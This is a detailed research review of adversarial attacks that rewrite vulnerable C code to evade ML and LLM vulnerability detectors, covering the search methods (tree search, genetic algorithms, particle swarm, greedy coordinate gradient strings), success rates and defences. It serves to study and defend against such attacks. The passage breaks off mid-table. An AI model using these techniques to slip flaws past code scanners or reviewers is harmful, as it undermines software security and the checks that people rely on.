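The rewritten program must also keep the flaw. If M is the classifier, 1 means "vulnerable" and T is a sequence of rewrites, an attack on a program x succeeds when

M(x) = 1, M(T(x)) = 0, and the flaw in x still triggers in T(x).

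A search can check the first two conditions by querying the model, but the model's answers don't show whether the third holds. They can even lead the search astray. A good detector lowers its score when a rewrite repairs the flaw, so a search that follows the score will favour such rewrites. This C fragment, for example, copies 80 bytes into a buffer of 64:

```c
char buf[64];
memcpy(buf, src, sizeof(buf) + 16);
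```

A rewrite might replace the fixed array with allocated memory of the same size:

```c
char *buf = malloc(64);
memcpy(buf, src, sizeof(buf) + 16);
```

On a 64-bit machine, `sizeof(buf)` is now the size of a pointer, 8 bytes. The program copies 24 bytes and no longer overflows the buffer, but a change in the model's answer would still look like a successful attack.

*AdVulCode* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) explicitly requires rewrites to preserve the vulnerability, as well as correct syntax and the program's behaviour. One of its 13 rules swaps arrays for allocated memory, so the example is close to this attack. Three later attacks change other parts of the program. *EaTVul* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adds code fragments written by ChatGPT, *NATGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reshapes loops and conditions in ways that a reviewer might accept, and *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues,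 2026) combines renaming with structural edits.

| | AdVulCode | EaTVul | NatGVD | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it chooses edits | Monte-Carlo tree search | Genetic algorithm | Tries every variant | Particle swarm |
| Detectors | SySeVR, a recurrent network, Devign | AST-EVD, Asteria, LineVul and others | Devign, ReVeal, ReGVD, UniXcoder, LineVul | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 |
| Data | SARD, NVD | SARD, Asterisk, OpenSSL and others | Devign, BigVul | Devign, DiverseVul, BigVul, D2A |
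| Access | Model outputs | Model outputs, overlapping training data | Labels only | Scores |
| Check on behaviour | Assumed from the rules | Filter on the fragments | Compiler, 100 files read by hand | Similarity to the original |
| Triggered the flaw afterwards | No | No | No | No |
| Success | 16–65% | 34–76% with one fragment, 86–100% with four | 2–53% | 75–97% |
| Compared with | ALERT | Random choice, two obfuscators | No rival's success rate | ALERT, DIP |

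The detectors differ in how they represent code. SySeVR reads slices as sequences of words. Devign and ReVeal turn a function into a graph of its syntax and dependencies, while ReGVD builds its graph by linking words that occur close together in the code. CodeBERT and its relatives are language models pre-trained on code, which researchers then train further on labelled functions. LineVul is a detector built on CodeBERT. (Devign is the name of both a detector and the dataset introduced with it.)

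### What the attacker may change

Renaming variables is the most common edit, appearing in 25 of the 28 publications on semantics-preserving transformations that Hort and colleagues collected. ALERT, the renaming attack in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), chooses names that look natural in context, and later researchers often use it as a baseline. But renaming has no effect on detectors that replace every name with a standard one, such as `variable_0`, before the model processes the code. Similarly, adding unrelated unused code has no effect on detectors that analyze only slices, which contain just the statements connected to a suspicious operation.

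AdVulCode avoids both problems by rewriting the existing statements. Its rules change operators, data types and how constants are written, and add calculations that have no effect to expressions. The attack first has to locate the flaw, which Yu and colleagues did using the patch that later fixed it. They then followed data and control dependencies to find the connected lines. An attacker who planted the flaw would already know where it is. The attack then uses the same kind of tree search as the attribution attack by Quiring and colleagues.

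In 2023 this attack fooled SySeVR on 16.48% of examples, the recurrent network on 27.92% and Devign on 65.20%. ALERT scored zero on SySeVR and Devign, which both standardise names, and 26.82% on the recurrent network. Yu and colleagues report an average lead of 27.59 percentage points, which is

(16.48 + 1.10 + 65.20) / 3.

Nearly all of the lead comes from the two detectors on which renaming could not have worked. Where both attacks could have worked, the lead was 1.10 points.

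Yu and colleagues also compared edits to lines connected to the flaw with edits to all other lines. Editing the connected lines left the detectors' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, 10 to 21 points lower than editing the others. The detectors therefore did respond to the relevant part of the program, but partly to how it was written.

EaTVul leaves the original statements alone. The attacker trains a substitute detector on public data, picks out harmless functions that lie close to its decision boundary, and finds the words in them that get most of the substitute's attention. ChatGPT then writes short fragments that contain those words. A genetic algorithm scores each fragment or combination s by

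Score(s) = ASR(D with s inserted) − λ × length(s),

where ASR is the attack success rate, D is a group of vulnerable programs and λ sets the penalty for length. It keeps the combinations that score well and joins them to make new ones. Because the score is an average over a group, the search looks for additions that work on many programs, whereas AdVulCode starts afresh for each one.

Liu, Cao and colleagues attacked only vulnerable functions that the detector had flagged, so their success rate directly measures missed flaws. According to the abstract, the rate is above 83% with more than two fragments, though the results include a case of 78% with three. On the same C code, two obfuscation tools had success rates between 20% and 66%, while EaTVul's ranged from 84% to more than 99%. Averaged over four datasets, choosing fragments at random succeeded on 45.4% of the 20 top-ranked flaws, compared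 with 79.8% for the genetic algorithm. Much of the effect therefore comes from the fragments themselves, before any search.

Some of the perfect scores also come from very few functions. The Asterisk dataset contains 102 vulnerable functions, so a 15% test set would include about 15 of them. If an attack succeeds on all 15, its true success rate could still be as low as 82%, at 95% confidence.

Rath and colleagues rule out additions like these because they assume the defender has tools to find dead code and people who review changes. Their attacker also sees only the classifier's label, not a score. Their attack, NatGVD, generates every variant it can make by applying one rule or two different rules, then tests them all rather than searching step by step. It made 28,828 variants of 178 functions in about six minutes, roughly 160 per function. An attack on a function counts as successful if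 the classifier labels any of its variants safe.

NatGVD succeeded on 33% of functions against Devign, 53% against ReVeal, 36% against ReGVD, 13% against UniXcoder, whose pre-training included syntax trees, and about 2% against LineVul. These rates seem to cover only the functions that the rules could transform, rather than all the flaws that the detectors had found. The LineVul rate fell from 2.10% to 2.07% when Rath and colleagues allowed more variants, which cannot happen if the set of functions stays the same. If so, even the 53% result would mean that the attack hid no more than a third of the flaws that ReVeal had found, because the rules applied to at most 62.82% of the detected flaws for any model. An attacker might do better, since many of the failures arose because the tool could not parse functions cut out of their projects.

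The success of attacks on LineVul depends heavily on which edits are permitted. EaTVul with four fragments succeeded on 93% to 100% of the functions, and NatGVD on about 2%. The two experiments used different datasets, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. LineVul processes code as a sequence of words. NatGVD mostly rearranges the existing words, while EaTVul adds words that its substitute detector associates with safe code.

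### How HogVul combines two searches

Yang and colleagues argue that attacks limited to one kind of edit miss combinations that would work. For example, a new name may affect the classifier's output only once the surrounding loop has changed. Their attack, HogVul, therefore runs two searches, which they call channels, one over names and one over control structures.

The renaming channel uses particle swarm optimisation. Each of 20 particles is a version of the program, described by the name it gives to each variable. The particles start from a mixture of similar and random names. Each one keeps a record of its own best version, meaning the one that has lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer the most, and all of them share a record of the best version found so far. A velocity V controls how readily a particle changes a name:

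V_new = ωV + C₁(own best − current) + C₂(shared best − current).

Over at most 20 rounds, ω falls from 1.5 to 0.6, C₁ falls from 1.3 to 0.6 and C₂ rises from 0.6 to 1.3, so the particles mostly explore independently at first and later move towards the shared best. Since names are not numbers, the search converts the velocity into a probability of changing the name, 1 / (1 + e^−V).

Suppose, as a simplification, that a difference counts as 1 when two names differ and 0 when they match. Halfway through the search, ω is 1.05 and both C₁ and C₂ are 0.95. If a variable has a velocity of 0.4, its current name matches the particle's own best and the shared best uses another name, the new velocity is

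1.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.37.

The probability of a change is then about 80%. If the shared best had used the current name as well, it would have been about 60%.

The structural channel counts the constructs in the program and samples one to rewrite, giving control structures such as loops and conditions 1.8 times the normal weight. It chooses where to edit by masking parts of the code and measuring how the model responds. Yang and colleagues call this a gradient analysis. A literal gradient analysis would require access to the model's internals, but their pseudocode uses only masked versions of the program.

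HogVul's two channels share the best program found so far. If one channel goes two rounds without lowering the model's confidence, HogVul switches to the other, which starts from that program, including its new names and structure. When renaming stops helping, HogVul therefore tries a different set of edits, whereas the hill-climbing search in the attribution example stopped once no single further edit helped.

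Yang and colleagues tested the choice of starting names, the renaming search and the structural edits separately, in pairs and all together. The full system did best, and each pair did better than either of its parts alone. These results support using two kinds of edits. They don't show how much the cooperation between the channels adds, because no version ran both channels without sharing the best solution between them.

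### How large the gain is

HogVul's two main baselines are ALERT and the dead-code insertion attack in *DIP* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2023). The figures are percentages of attempts that changed the classifier's answer.

| Dataset | Classifier | ALERT | DIP | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | CodeT5 | 81.51 | 53.05 | 97.28 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 78.35 | 59.75 | 89.71 |
| Devign | GraphCodeBERT | 79.02 | 49.45 | 91.60 |
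| DiverseVul | CodeT5 | 59.98 | 74.53 | 96.50 |
| DiverseVul | CodeBERT | 44.89 | 67.68 | 80.61 |
| DiverseVul | GraphCodeBERT | 46.15 | 59.59 | 81.73 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 48.14 | 72.32 | 84.76 |
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 56.02 | 67.65 | 75.29 |
| BigVul | GraphCodeBERT | 56.06 | 56.00 | 90.00 |

Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 26.05%, which is a difference in percentage points and the mean of the gains over ALERT (26.37) and DIP (25.72). The nine results give 25.27 for DIP, so the reported figure may have two digits swapped, and the overall gain is closer to 25.8 points.

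An attacker with both older tools would use whichever worked better on the target. HogVul's average gain over the better baseline in each row is about 16.8 points. The gain is even smaller over newer attacks. On the Devign dataset, the 2023 attack CODA averaged 88.27% over the same three classifiers, about four points behind HogVul. The attack in *Statement-level Adversarial Attack on Vulnerability Detection Models via Out-Of-Distribution Features* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reached 91.52% on CodeBERT and 89.11% on GraphCodeBERT. HogVul was slightly behind on the first and slightly ahead on the second.

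HogVul's advantage is clearer in the number of queries it needs. With a budget of 30,000 queries, it attacked 436 samples, using about 69 queries for each, and succeeded on 88.18% of them. With the same budget, ALERT attacked 76 samples with 66.05% success, and DIP attacked 135 with 70.74%. HogVul also worked on code from OpenSSL and NGINX, two projects in the D2A dataset that were not in the other datasets. Without new tuning, it succeeded on 90% to 96% of attempts, while DIP succeeded on 36% to 84%.

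If each query had an independent 3% chance of changing the classifier's answer, at least one of 69 unguided queries would succeed about 88% of the time. Real variants are not independent, as NatGVD's 2% against LineVul shows, but the calculation shows why a random search with the same edits and budget would be a useful comparison. Yang and colleagues don't report one. They compare the swarm with three other search methods by plotting their paths and measuring how tightly the final candidates cluster, which doesn't show how often each method succeeds.

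The success rates also mix the two kinds of error. HogVul's stated goal is to reverse the correct label, whichever it is, so turning a safe function into a false alarm counts as much as hiding a flaw. Let r be the reported success rate and s the share of attacked functions that are vulnerable. Even if every safe function changed its label, the share of flaws hidden must be at least

(r − (1 − s)) / s.

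Yang and colleagues balanced their DiverseVul sample, so s should be about one half. The 80.61% result for CodeBERT then implies that the attack hid at least 61% of the flaws, and the 96.50% result for CodeT5 implies at least 93%. Yang and colleagues don't describe balancing BigVul, which has about 10,000 vulnerable functions and 177,000 safe ones. If the functions they attacked were in the same proportions, false alarms alone could account for a 90% success rate.

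Yang and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a separate test on functions labelled as vulnerable. The share that the classifiers missed rose in every setting, and the increase was especially large in four. They published this result only as a chart, so there are no exact figures for the outcome most relevant to an attacker.

### Whether the flaw survives

None of the four experiments ran a rewritten program to see whether its flaw still triggered. Their datasets consist largely of isolated functions, which makes such a test difficult. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed equivalent rewrites preserve the flaw, and that this assumption can fail, for instance when a rewrite makes a program allocate memory and the program runs out.

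Code that somebody adds can also stop the program from reaching the flaw. In the next function, a long `src` overflows `name`:

```c
void copy_name(char *src) {
    char name[16];
    /* added code */
    strcpy(name, src);
}
```

If the added code contains a `return` that always runs, the copy never happens. Liu, Cao and colleagues removed fragments that didn't compile or that had data dependencies on the original program. A bare `return` passes both tests because it uses none of the program's data, and their method can select both `return` and `break`. They describe all the fragments as dead code, but one that they print runs a loop that outputs ten lines, which would change what the program does if execution reached it.

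HogVul has the weakest evidence that its rewrites preserve behaviour. It defines an attack as requiring unchanged behaviour, but it reports CodeBLEU, which averages four kinds of similarity between two pieces of code. Similar code can behave differently. For example, changing `i <= n` to `i < n` deletes one character and can remove an overflow.

The printed examples also raise doubts. One of HogVul's rules turns a `switch` statement into a chain of `if` and `else if`. The example has no `break` between its cases, so in C the program would continue from the first case into the next. After the rewrite it runs only one of them, and a flaw in the second case can no longer be reached through the first. The missing `break` may be shorthand, but a tool that followed the example exactly would change the program's behavior. Another example illustrates DIP by adding a variable of type `string` to a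 function from the Linux kernel. C has no such type, so the line wouldn't compile.

Rath and colleagues did more to avoid changing what the programs do. Their tool skips places where an edit could be unsafe, such as a condition that calls a function with possible side effects. All their rewritten Devign files compiled, and two of the researchers compared 100 of these files with the originals by hand and found no change in meaning.

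That check may still miss variants that have lost the flaw, because the attack chooses from many variants of each function. Suppose the rewriting accidentally removed the flaw from 1% of variants. A random sample of 100 files would include none of these about 37% of the time. But with 160 variants for each function, and errors spread independently, about 80% of functions would have at least one variant without the flaw. A good detector would correctly label those variants safe, and the experiment would count them as successful attacks. Checking the successful variants would be more informative than checking a random sample of all variants.

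In Strike, a newer attack from *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026), a final variant counts as a success only if it passes every static check that applies to its edits. This should remove many broken programs, but static checks don't run the code, so they cannot confirm that a particular input still triggers the flaw.

### Whether the flaw was ever there

Some of the vulnerabilities that these attacks appear to hide may never have existed. *Out of Distribution Out of Luck* (2026) cites earlier findings that 20% to 71% of labels in vulnerability datasets are inaccurate. When a function is wrongly labeled vulnerable and the detector makes the same error, an attack that changes the prediction makes it correct.

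An attack may find it unusually easy to change a detector's answer on functions that are labelled vulnerable but contain no real flaw. The detector must have flagged these functions for some other reason, perhaps a style or a set of names common in code labelled vulnerable, and a rewrite can change both. In a hypothetical example, a detector flags 100 functions labelled vulnerable, of which 70 contain a real flaw. The attack changes the answer for 28 of the 70 and for 27 of the other 30. The reported success rate is 55%, but the attack has hidden only 40% of the real flaws.

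If a share η of the attacked functions have no flaw, the worst case is that the attack flips all of them. A reported success rate r then means that it hid at least (r − η) / (1 − η) of the real flaws. With η at 20%, that minimum is 87.5% for a reported rate of 90% and about 41% for a rate of 53%. With η at 71%, the first minimum falls to about 66% and the second to zero. The highest success rates therefore hold up fairly well despite label errors, provided that they count only missed flaws, but more moderate results like NatGVD's are less secure.

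SARD, which AdVulCode and EaTVul both used, has less of this problem because many of its programs are test cases with deliberate flaws. But those programs are artificial and resemble one another. Yu and colleagues suspect that this similarity lowered their success rate, so results on SARD may be higher or lower than results on ordinary software.

### From CodeBERT to the tools of 2026

HogVul is a 2026 attack on three older models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT from 2020 and CodeT5 from 2021. All three are small by current standards, and in these experiments they classify one function at a time, without access to the rest of the project and without running any code. The results are directly relevant to teams that still scan code with such classifiers. The exact success rates are uncertain because the checks on the rewritten code were flawed, but several groups using different edits have changed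 these classifiers' outputs on a large share of functions.

The results are weaker evidence about other tools, partly because HogVul needs a numerical score after each query, which a service that answers in words may not provide. *Shield broken* calls attacks that need confidence scores impractical against real black-box systems and proposes an attack that estimates the missing information from labels alone. NatGVD also works without scores if the attacker can submit hundreds of variants.

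Different kinds of models may also respond to different edits. The contrast between EaTVul and NatGVD on LineVul is a reason not to assume that a success rate on one detector will hold for another, even within the same generation. General-purpose language models were trained on far more code than CodeBERT and can explain why they consider a function unsafe, so they might depend less on its wording. Early evidence is mixed. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), edits that kept the syntax valid hid at least 87% of the correctly detected vulnerabilities from most of the models tested, but 44% from GPT-5-mini.

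## Optimised edits against language-model detectors

In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, the source of the GPT-5-mini figure above, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) attacked language models without needing scores from them. They ran the search on a model whose internals they could see, then reused the results against other models.

They collected 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions, 3,000 from the PrimeVul dataset and 1,000 each from BigVul and DiverseVul, and showed them one at a time to six language models, which had to label each function "vulnerable" or "benign". Anyone can download four of the models: Llama 3.1 8B, StarCoder2-15B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeAstra, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in finding vulnerabilities. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, are OpenAI models that outsiders can only query.

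### One string for many functions

The attacker can rename a variable, add a comment, add a branch that never runs, or add lines for the preprocessor (the program that prepares C code for the compiler). None of these edits is meant to change what the program does. Sun and colleagues tested two kinds of preprocessor line, making five kinds of edit in all.

Each edit carries a short string of characters, and most of the effect depends on which string it is. To choose one, Sun and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient, a method that earlier researchers had developed to make chatbots ignore their safety training. Write x ⊕ σ for a function x with the string σ added, and S for a small sample of vulnerable functions. In essence, the search looks for a string with a low value of

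L(σ) = − Σ over x in S of log p("benign" | x ⊕ σ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer "benign". The gradient of L gives a rough estimate of which replacements within the string would lower it. The search tries a batch of those replacements, keeps the best and repeats. Computing a gradient requires the model's internals, so Sun and colleagues did most of this work on a substitute, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

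A string that works on all ten functions in the sample has a fair chance of working on others, so the attacker can reuse it. One search for such a string, on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, took about 20 hours on a single graphics processor. Attacking another function then takes no further search, whereas HogVul used about 69 queries per function.

### Complete resistance

Let D be the vulnerable functions that a model detects before any attack, and F_k the members of D that edit k turns into "benign". Then

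conditional attack success of edit k = |F_k| / |D|,

union success = |F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ F₃ ∪ F₄ ∪ F₅| / |D|,

complete resistance = 1 − union success.

The first measure is the usual attack success rate for a single edit. It suits an attacker who gets one attempt and must pick an edit in advance. Union success suits an attacker who can try all five edits and submit whichever works. The model's original recall multiplied by its complete resistance gives the share of all flaws that it still finds under every edit.

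CodeAstra detected 3,454 of the 5,000 functions, a recall of 69%, but only four stayed detected under all five edits. Its complete resistance is therefore 0.12% (4 of 3,454), and its recall under attack is 0.08% (4 of 5,000). GPT-5-mini kept 56% of its detections.

| Model | Success of single edits, strings from the substitute | Detections kept under all five | Benign functions flagged before any attack |
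|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27–99% | Under 1% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35–99% | Under 1% | 17% |
| CodeAstra | 5–79% | Under 1% | 70% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 0.2–87% | 12% | – |
| GPT-4o | 19–72% | 13% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11–28% | 56% | 54% |

The five edits have a mean success rate of about 19% against both StarCoder2 and GPT-5-mini, so the two models would look equally robust in a test that reported only averages. But nearly all of StarCoder2's failures come from one edit that succeeds 87% of the time, while GPT-5-mini's are spread over all five. As a result, StarCoder2 resists all five edits in only 12% of cases, compared with 56% for GPT-5-mini.

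GPT-5-mini's failures also overlap. If the five edits had worked independently of one another, at least one would have succeeded on

1 − (0.894 × 0.817 × 0.719 × 0.784 × 0.824) ≈ 66%

of the detected functions. The actual figure was 44%, so some functions must be easy to hide in several ways and others hard to hide in any of them. Longer functions were slightly harder to hide, though the correlation between length and the number of successful edits was weak (−0.17).

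### What the optimisation adds

Sun and colleagues tested whether any odd-looking text would confuse a model by replacing the optimised string in a comment with random text of the same length. Against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the random text hid 13.2% of the detected flaws and the optimised string hid 91.5%, so the particular characters clearly matter. The comparison didn't include an attacker who tries many random strings and keeps the best, which might close part of the gap without using gradients.

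With renaming, by contrast, optimising on a substitute model hardly helped. Random new names fooled the models 7% to 30% of the time, and names optimised on the 14-billion-parameter substitute did so 1% to 35% of the time. Optimising on the target itself raised the success of renaming from 27% to 93% against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and from 5% to 85% against CodeAstra. Substitutes with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were nearly useless, with 6% to 7% success against the larger Qwen model. A company that builds its detector on a downloadable model loses any protection it would have had from keeping the model secret.

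Searching on the target did not always help, however. Against Llama, comments optimised on the substitute succeeded 65% of the time, but comments optimised on Llama itself succeeded only 42% of the time. A perfect search on Llama would have done at least as well as the substitute's comments, so the actual search must have missed good solutions. Sun and colleagues saw a similar problem on the substitute, where the loss L fell steadily for names but kept oscillating for comments. A better search would probably lower the complete-resistance figures further.

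The strings still worked when Sun and colleagues replaced their detailed prompt with a short one, and the two edits they tried succeeded more than 97% of the time. Adding randomness to GPT-4o's answers lowered union success only from 87% to 85%.

### Whether GPT-5-mini is robust or merely different

Outsiders cannot compute gradients on GPT-5-mini, so the 56% measures its resistance to strings made for a Qwen model. Sun and colleagues argue that the choice of substitute model does not explain this resistance. Using names optimised on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model instead raised the success rate against GPT-5-mini only from 10.6% to 13.4%.

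But both substitutes belong to the same family, and GPT-5-mini may respond to different strings. For example, comments optimised on the Qwen substitute fooled StarCoder2 4% of the time, while comments optimised on StarCoder2 itself fooled it 70% of the time. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a similar divide in attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. Strings optimised on a small Qwen model succeeded more than 20% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

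The low rate shows real protection against an attacker limited to borrowed strings. It is much weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who can query GPT-5-mini many times and adapt to its answers, which Sun and colleagues did not test.

### Three defences

Sun and colleagues' simplest defence deletes comments and preprocessor lines before the code reaches the model. This reduced the success of three of the five edits to zero, but renaming and dead code still work. Those two succeeded 31% and 19% of the time on GPT-4o, so if sanitising changed nothing else, the rate at which at least one edit succeeds would fall from 87% to between 31% and 50%.

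Sun and colleagues see it as a drawback that sanitising also changes the model's answers on unattacked code. Llama's detections rose from 1,552 to 1,685 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's from 1,121 to 1,179. They are right that a model should not depend on comments in this way, but more detections are hardly a drawback in themselves. False alarms fell for Qwen, GPT-4o and CodeAstra, and rose by less than two percentage points for Llama and GPT-5-mini. Removing preprocessor lines may be the greater danger, because they sometimes hold part of the program, such as the size of a buffer, that a detector may need to recognise an overflow.

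The second defence makes five copies of a function, renames up to two randomly chosen variables in each, and takes a majority vote. Against names optimised on the target, it helped only a little:

| Model | Success without voting | Success with voting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.6% |
| CodeAstra | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 16.3% | 14.6% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the optimised names withstand small random changes. A simpler explanation is that the defence usually leaves the harmful name in place. In a function with ten variables, renaming two of them has a one-in-five chance of removing that name from a given copy, and about a 6% chance of removing it from at least three of the five copies. Giving every variable a standard name, as some older detectors do, would always remove the harmful name, but would also remove any clues in the original names.

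The third defence is adversarial training. Sun and colleagues trained Llama further on vulnerable functions that contained the edits, along with unedited vulnerable and benign ones. They then reran the search on the retrained model. This is a fairer test than reusing the old strings, which the model might have memorised.

| Edit | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 43.5% | 89.6% |
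| Comment | 42.0% | 0.2% |
| Preprocessor, conditional block | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Preprocessor, macro | 65.5% | 16.9% |
| Dead code | 86.7% | 68.2% |
| Any of the five | 99.9% | 96.1% |

The training almost completely blocked two kinds of attack, but renaming became twice as effective. Llama's complete resistance rose from 0.13% to 3.88%, while its recall on ordinary code fell from 31.0% to 24.7%. Multiplying the two gives recall under attack, which rose from about 0.04% to about 1%. This one-point gain is much smaller than the six-point loss on ordinary code. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop in ordinary recall to a shift towards answering "vulnerable", but such a shift would have raised recall.

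Sun and colleagues did not test the defences in combination. Deleting comments and preprocessor lines, standardising names and removing dead code would together block all five edits in their present form. An attacker would then have to rewrite working statements, as the tree searches in the earlier sections do.

### How sure it is that the programs still work

Sun and colleagues could not run these isolated functions, so they checked the full set with a parser, which found no new syntax errors in about 99.5% of the edited functions. They also gathered 2,000 vulnerable functions that compile on their own, of which CodeAstra detected 1,434. All 1,434 still compiled after each edit except renaming, where 131 failed because the new name interfered with something that the standard headers define. They counted these 131 as failed attacks.

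Four of the five edits need little checking beyond compiling the program, because a compiler discards comments and a branch whose condition is always false cannot run. The argument that the flaw survives is therefore much stronger here than for HogVul, which rewrites loops and conditions.

Renaming is less certain. Sun and colleagues describe it as replacing the variable's name wherever it occurs in the text. Applied literally to this line, a change from `len` to `size`

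```c
int len = strlen(s);
```

would give

```c
int size = strsize(s);
```

The function `strsize` does not exist, but the line would pass the compilation check because the researchers used a setting that allows calls to undeclared functions. Some renaming successes may therefore involve broken programs. The other edits don't have this problem, and they account for most of the highest success rates.

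A person would also notice many of these edits. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the optimised strings often look unnatural, especially as variable names, and that a style checker or a project's naming rules might reject them. This limits the attack where people read the code, as they usually do in open-source projects, but matters less where nobody reviews the code after a scan.

As in the HogVul tests, each model received only one function at a time, although a real flaw may depend on the function's callers or the definitions of its data types. A detector with access to the whole project would have more evidence to counter a misleading string, but an attacker would also have more places to put one.

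### Detectors that flag too much

Before any attack, CodeAstra flagged 69% of vulnerable functions and 70% of benign ones (350 of 500), so its alarms did not help tell the two apart. The attack cut the detection rate for vulnerable functions to almost nothing. This shows that a string can control the model's answer, but a team that relied on CodeAstra would already have been unprotected.

The other downloadable models flagged fewer functions, including fewer of the vulnerable ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B flagged 22% of the vulnerable functions and 11% of the benign ones, and Llama flagged 31% and 17%. Both were therefore only about twice as likely to flag a vulnerable function as a benign one.

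Complete resistance is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because a program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would score 100%. GPT-5-mini flagged 54% of the benign functions, which may partly explain its good result. False alarms can't be the whole explanation, though, since CodeAstra raised even more and kept almost none of its detections.

Sun and colleagues found that every benign function the models had classified correctly was still classified as benign after the edits. They take this as a sign that the attack specifically hides flaws, but a string that pushed every answer towards "benign" would produce the same result. It would be more informative to test the strings on the 350 benign functions that CodeAstra had wrongly flagged. If the strings changed those answers to "benign" too, they would be working regardless of what the code contained.

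Newer models still raise too many false alarms. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which promotes a specialised model of its own, tested six leading models on C code. Four of them found at least 95% of the vulnerable functions, but at least 42% of their alarms were false.

### Newer models

All six models in the study are now well behind the best available, and nobody seems to have published the same test on their successors. The closest results, which come from other tasks or from edits without optimisation, don't suggest that greater capability alone solves the problem.

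More capable models are not always less dependent on names. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could work out what short programs do when they run. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.2% on the original programs. With the variables renamed, GPT-5.2 scored 75.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.4%. This was not a vulnerability test, but it shows that models with identical scores on ordinary code can differ greatly in their robustness to renaming.

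*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate as an agent fell from 63.3% to 45.0% after fixed edits such as renaming and added dead code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that the model also failed to flag a six-line snippet that GPT-5 had rewritten to evade detection. In this single example, GPT-5.6 Sol worked out what the snippet did but misjudged it as not a confirmed vulnerability.

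Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) found in *SEVRA-BENCH* that persuasive text around the code can also sway language-model reviewers, although the strongest of the eight they tested usually resisted it. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked reviewers that could run code, built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks that changed only text or comments succeeded 1.3% to 8.2% of the time, compared with 15.7% to 20.8% for attacks that changed the code itself.

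## Tests with fixed rewrites and no adversary

In fixed-rewrite tests, researchers choose the changes without using the detector's output, so the tests measure how well it handles ordinary variation in code. They can also show which features of the code affect its output. If accuracy falls when researchers add a comment to every function, the detector's output must depend on comments.

The result also sets a minimum for the harm that a search could do. Suppose a model is right about a share a of the files, and a rewrite turns a share b from right to wrong and a share c from wrong to right. Accuracy then falls by b − c. A search with this rewrite among its options could fool the model on at least b of the files, so

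attack success rate ≥ b / a ≥ (b − c) / a.

This holds only if the rewrite leaves the flaw in place. Researchers often report only the drop in accuracy, which can be close to zero even when b is large.

### Eleven rewrites and six classifiers

Risse and Böhme tested CodeBERT and five similar classifiers: GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa and PLBart. Five of the six came from the public leaderboard for the Devign data, where UniXcoder ranked first at the time.

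Three of the eleven rewrites change a function's header by renaming the function, giving its parameters random names or reordering them. Four change comments and spacing, and one of these pastes code from the training set into a comment. Three add or move code, for example by putting the function's body into a separate function. The last applies one of the other ten, chosen at random for each function.

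Accuracy on Devign fell by 0.025 on average, from 0.657. On VulDeePecker, a set of 61,600 C and C++ samples, the F1 score fell by 0.043 from about 0.87. The averages hide large differences between rewrites on Devign:

| Rewrite | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Add white space | Under 1 point on average |
| Rename the parameters or the function, or remove comments | About 1 point or less |
| Reorder the parameters | 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the model |
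| Add another function and call it | 1.8 to 18.1 points |
| Add training code as a comment | 2.1 to 11.5 points |

Comments don't affect whether a function overflows a buffer, so the last row is clear evidence that the models rely on an irrelevant cue. They may partly be recognising text that they saw in training. Moving the body into a separate function had a large effect only on CodeBERT, and a simple comment hurt UniXcoder much more than the other models.

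By the formula above, a search that could use these rewrites would succeed on at least 0.025 / 0.657, or about 4%, of the functions that the models had classified correctly. The true figure is probably far higher. Random new names lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but ALERT, which searches for misleading names, changed CodeBERT's prediction in 78% of attempts on Devign.

The test also doesn't show whether the rewrites mainly hid flaws or mainly caused false alarms. Risse and Böhme list recall and false-positive rates, but these seem to come from different points in training, so they can't be combined to settle the question. UniXcoder's rates on unmodified code would imply an accuracy of 83%, but the same table lists 69%.

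### Training on one rewrite and testing on another

Earlier researchers had found that training a model on rewritten code restores much of the lost accuracy. The model might have learned to ignore irrelevant details, or it might have learned to handle that one rewrite. Risse and Böhme designed a procedure to tell these apart:

1. Train a model on the original functions and record its score on the original test set.
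2. Apply one rewrite to the test set and score the same model again.
3. Apply that rewrite to the training set too, train a new model and score it on the rewritten test set.
4. Score the new model on test sets that use each of the other rewrites.

They repeated this for every rewrite, which gave 110 combinations in which the training and test rewrites differ for each model and dataset. The table shows the average change from the score in step 1.

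| Training set | Test set | Accuracy, Devign | F1, VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
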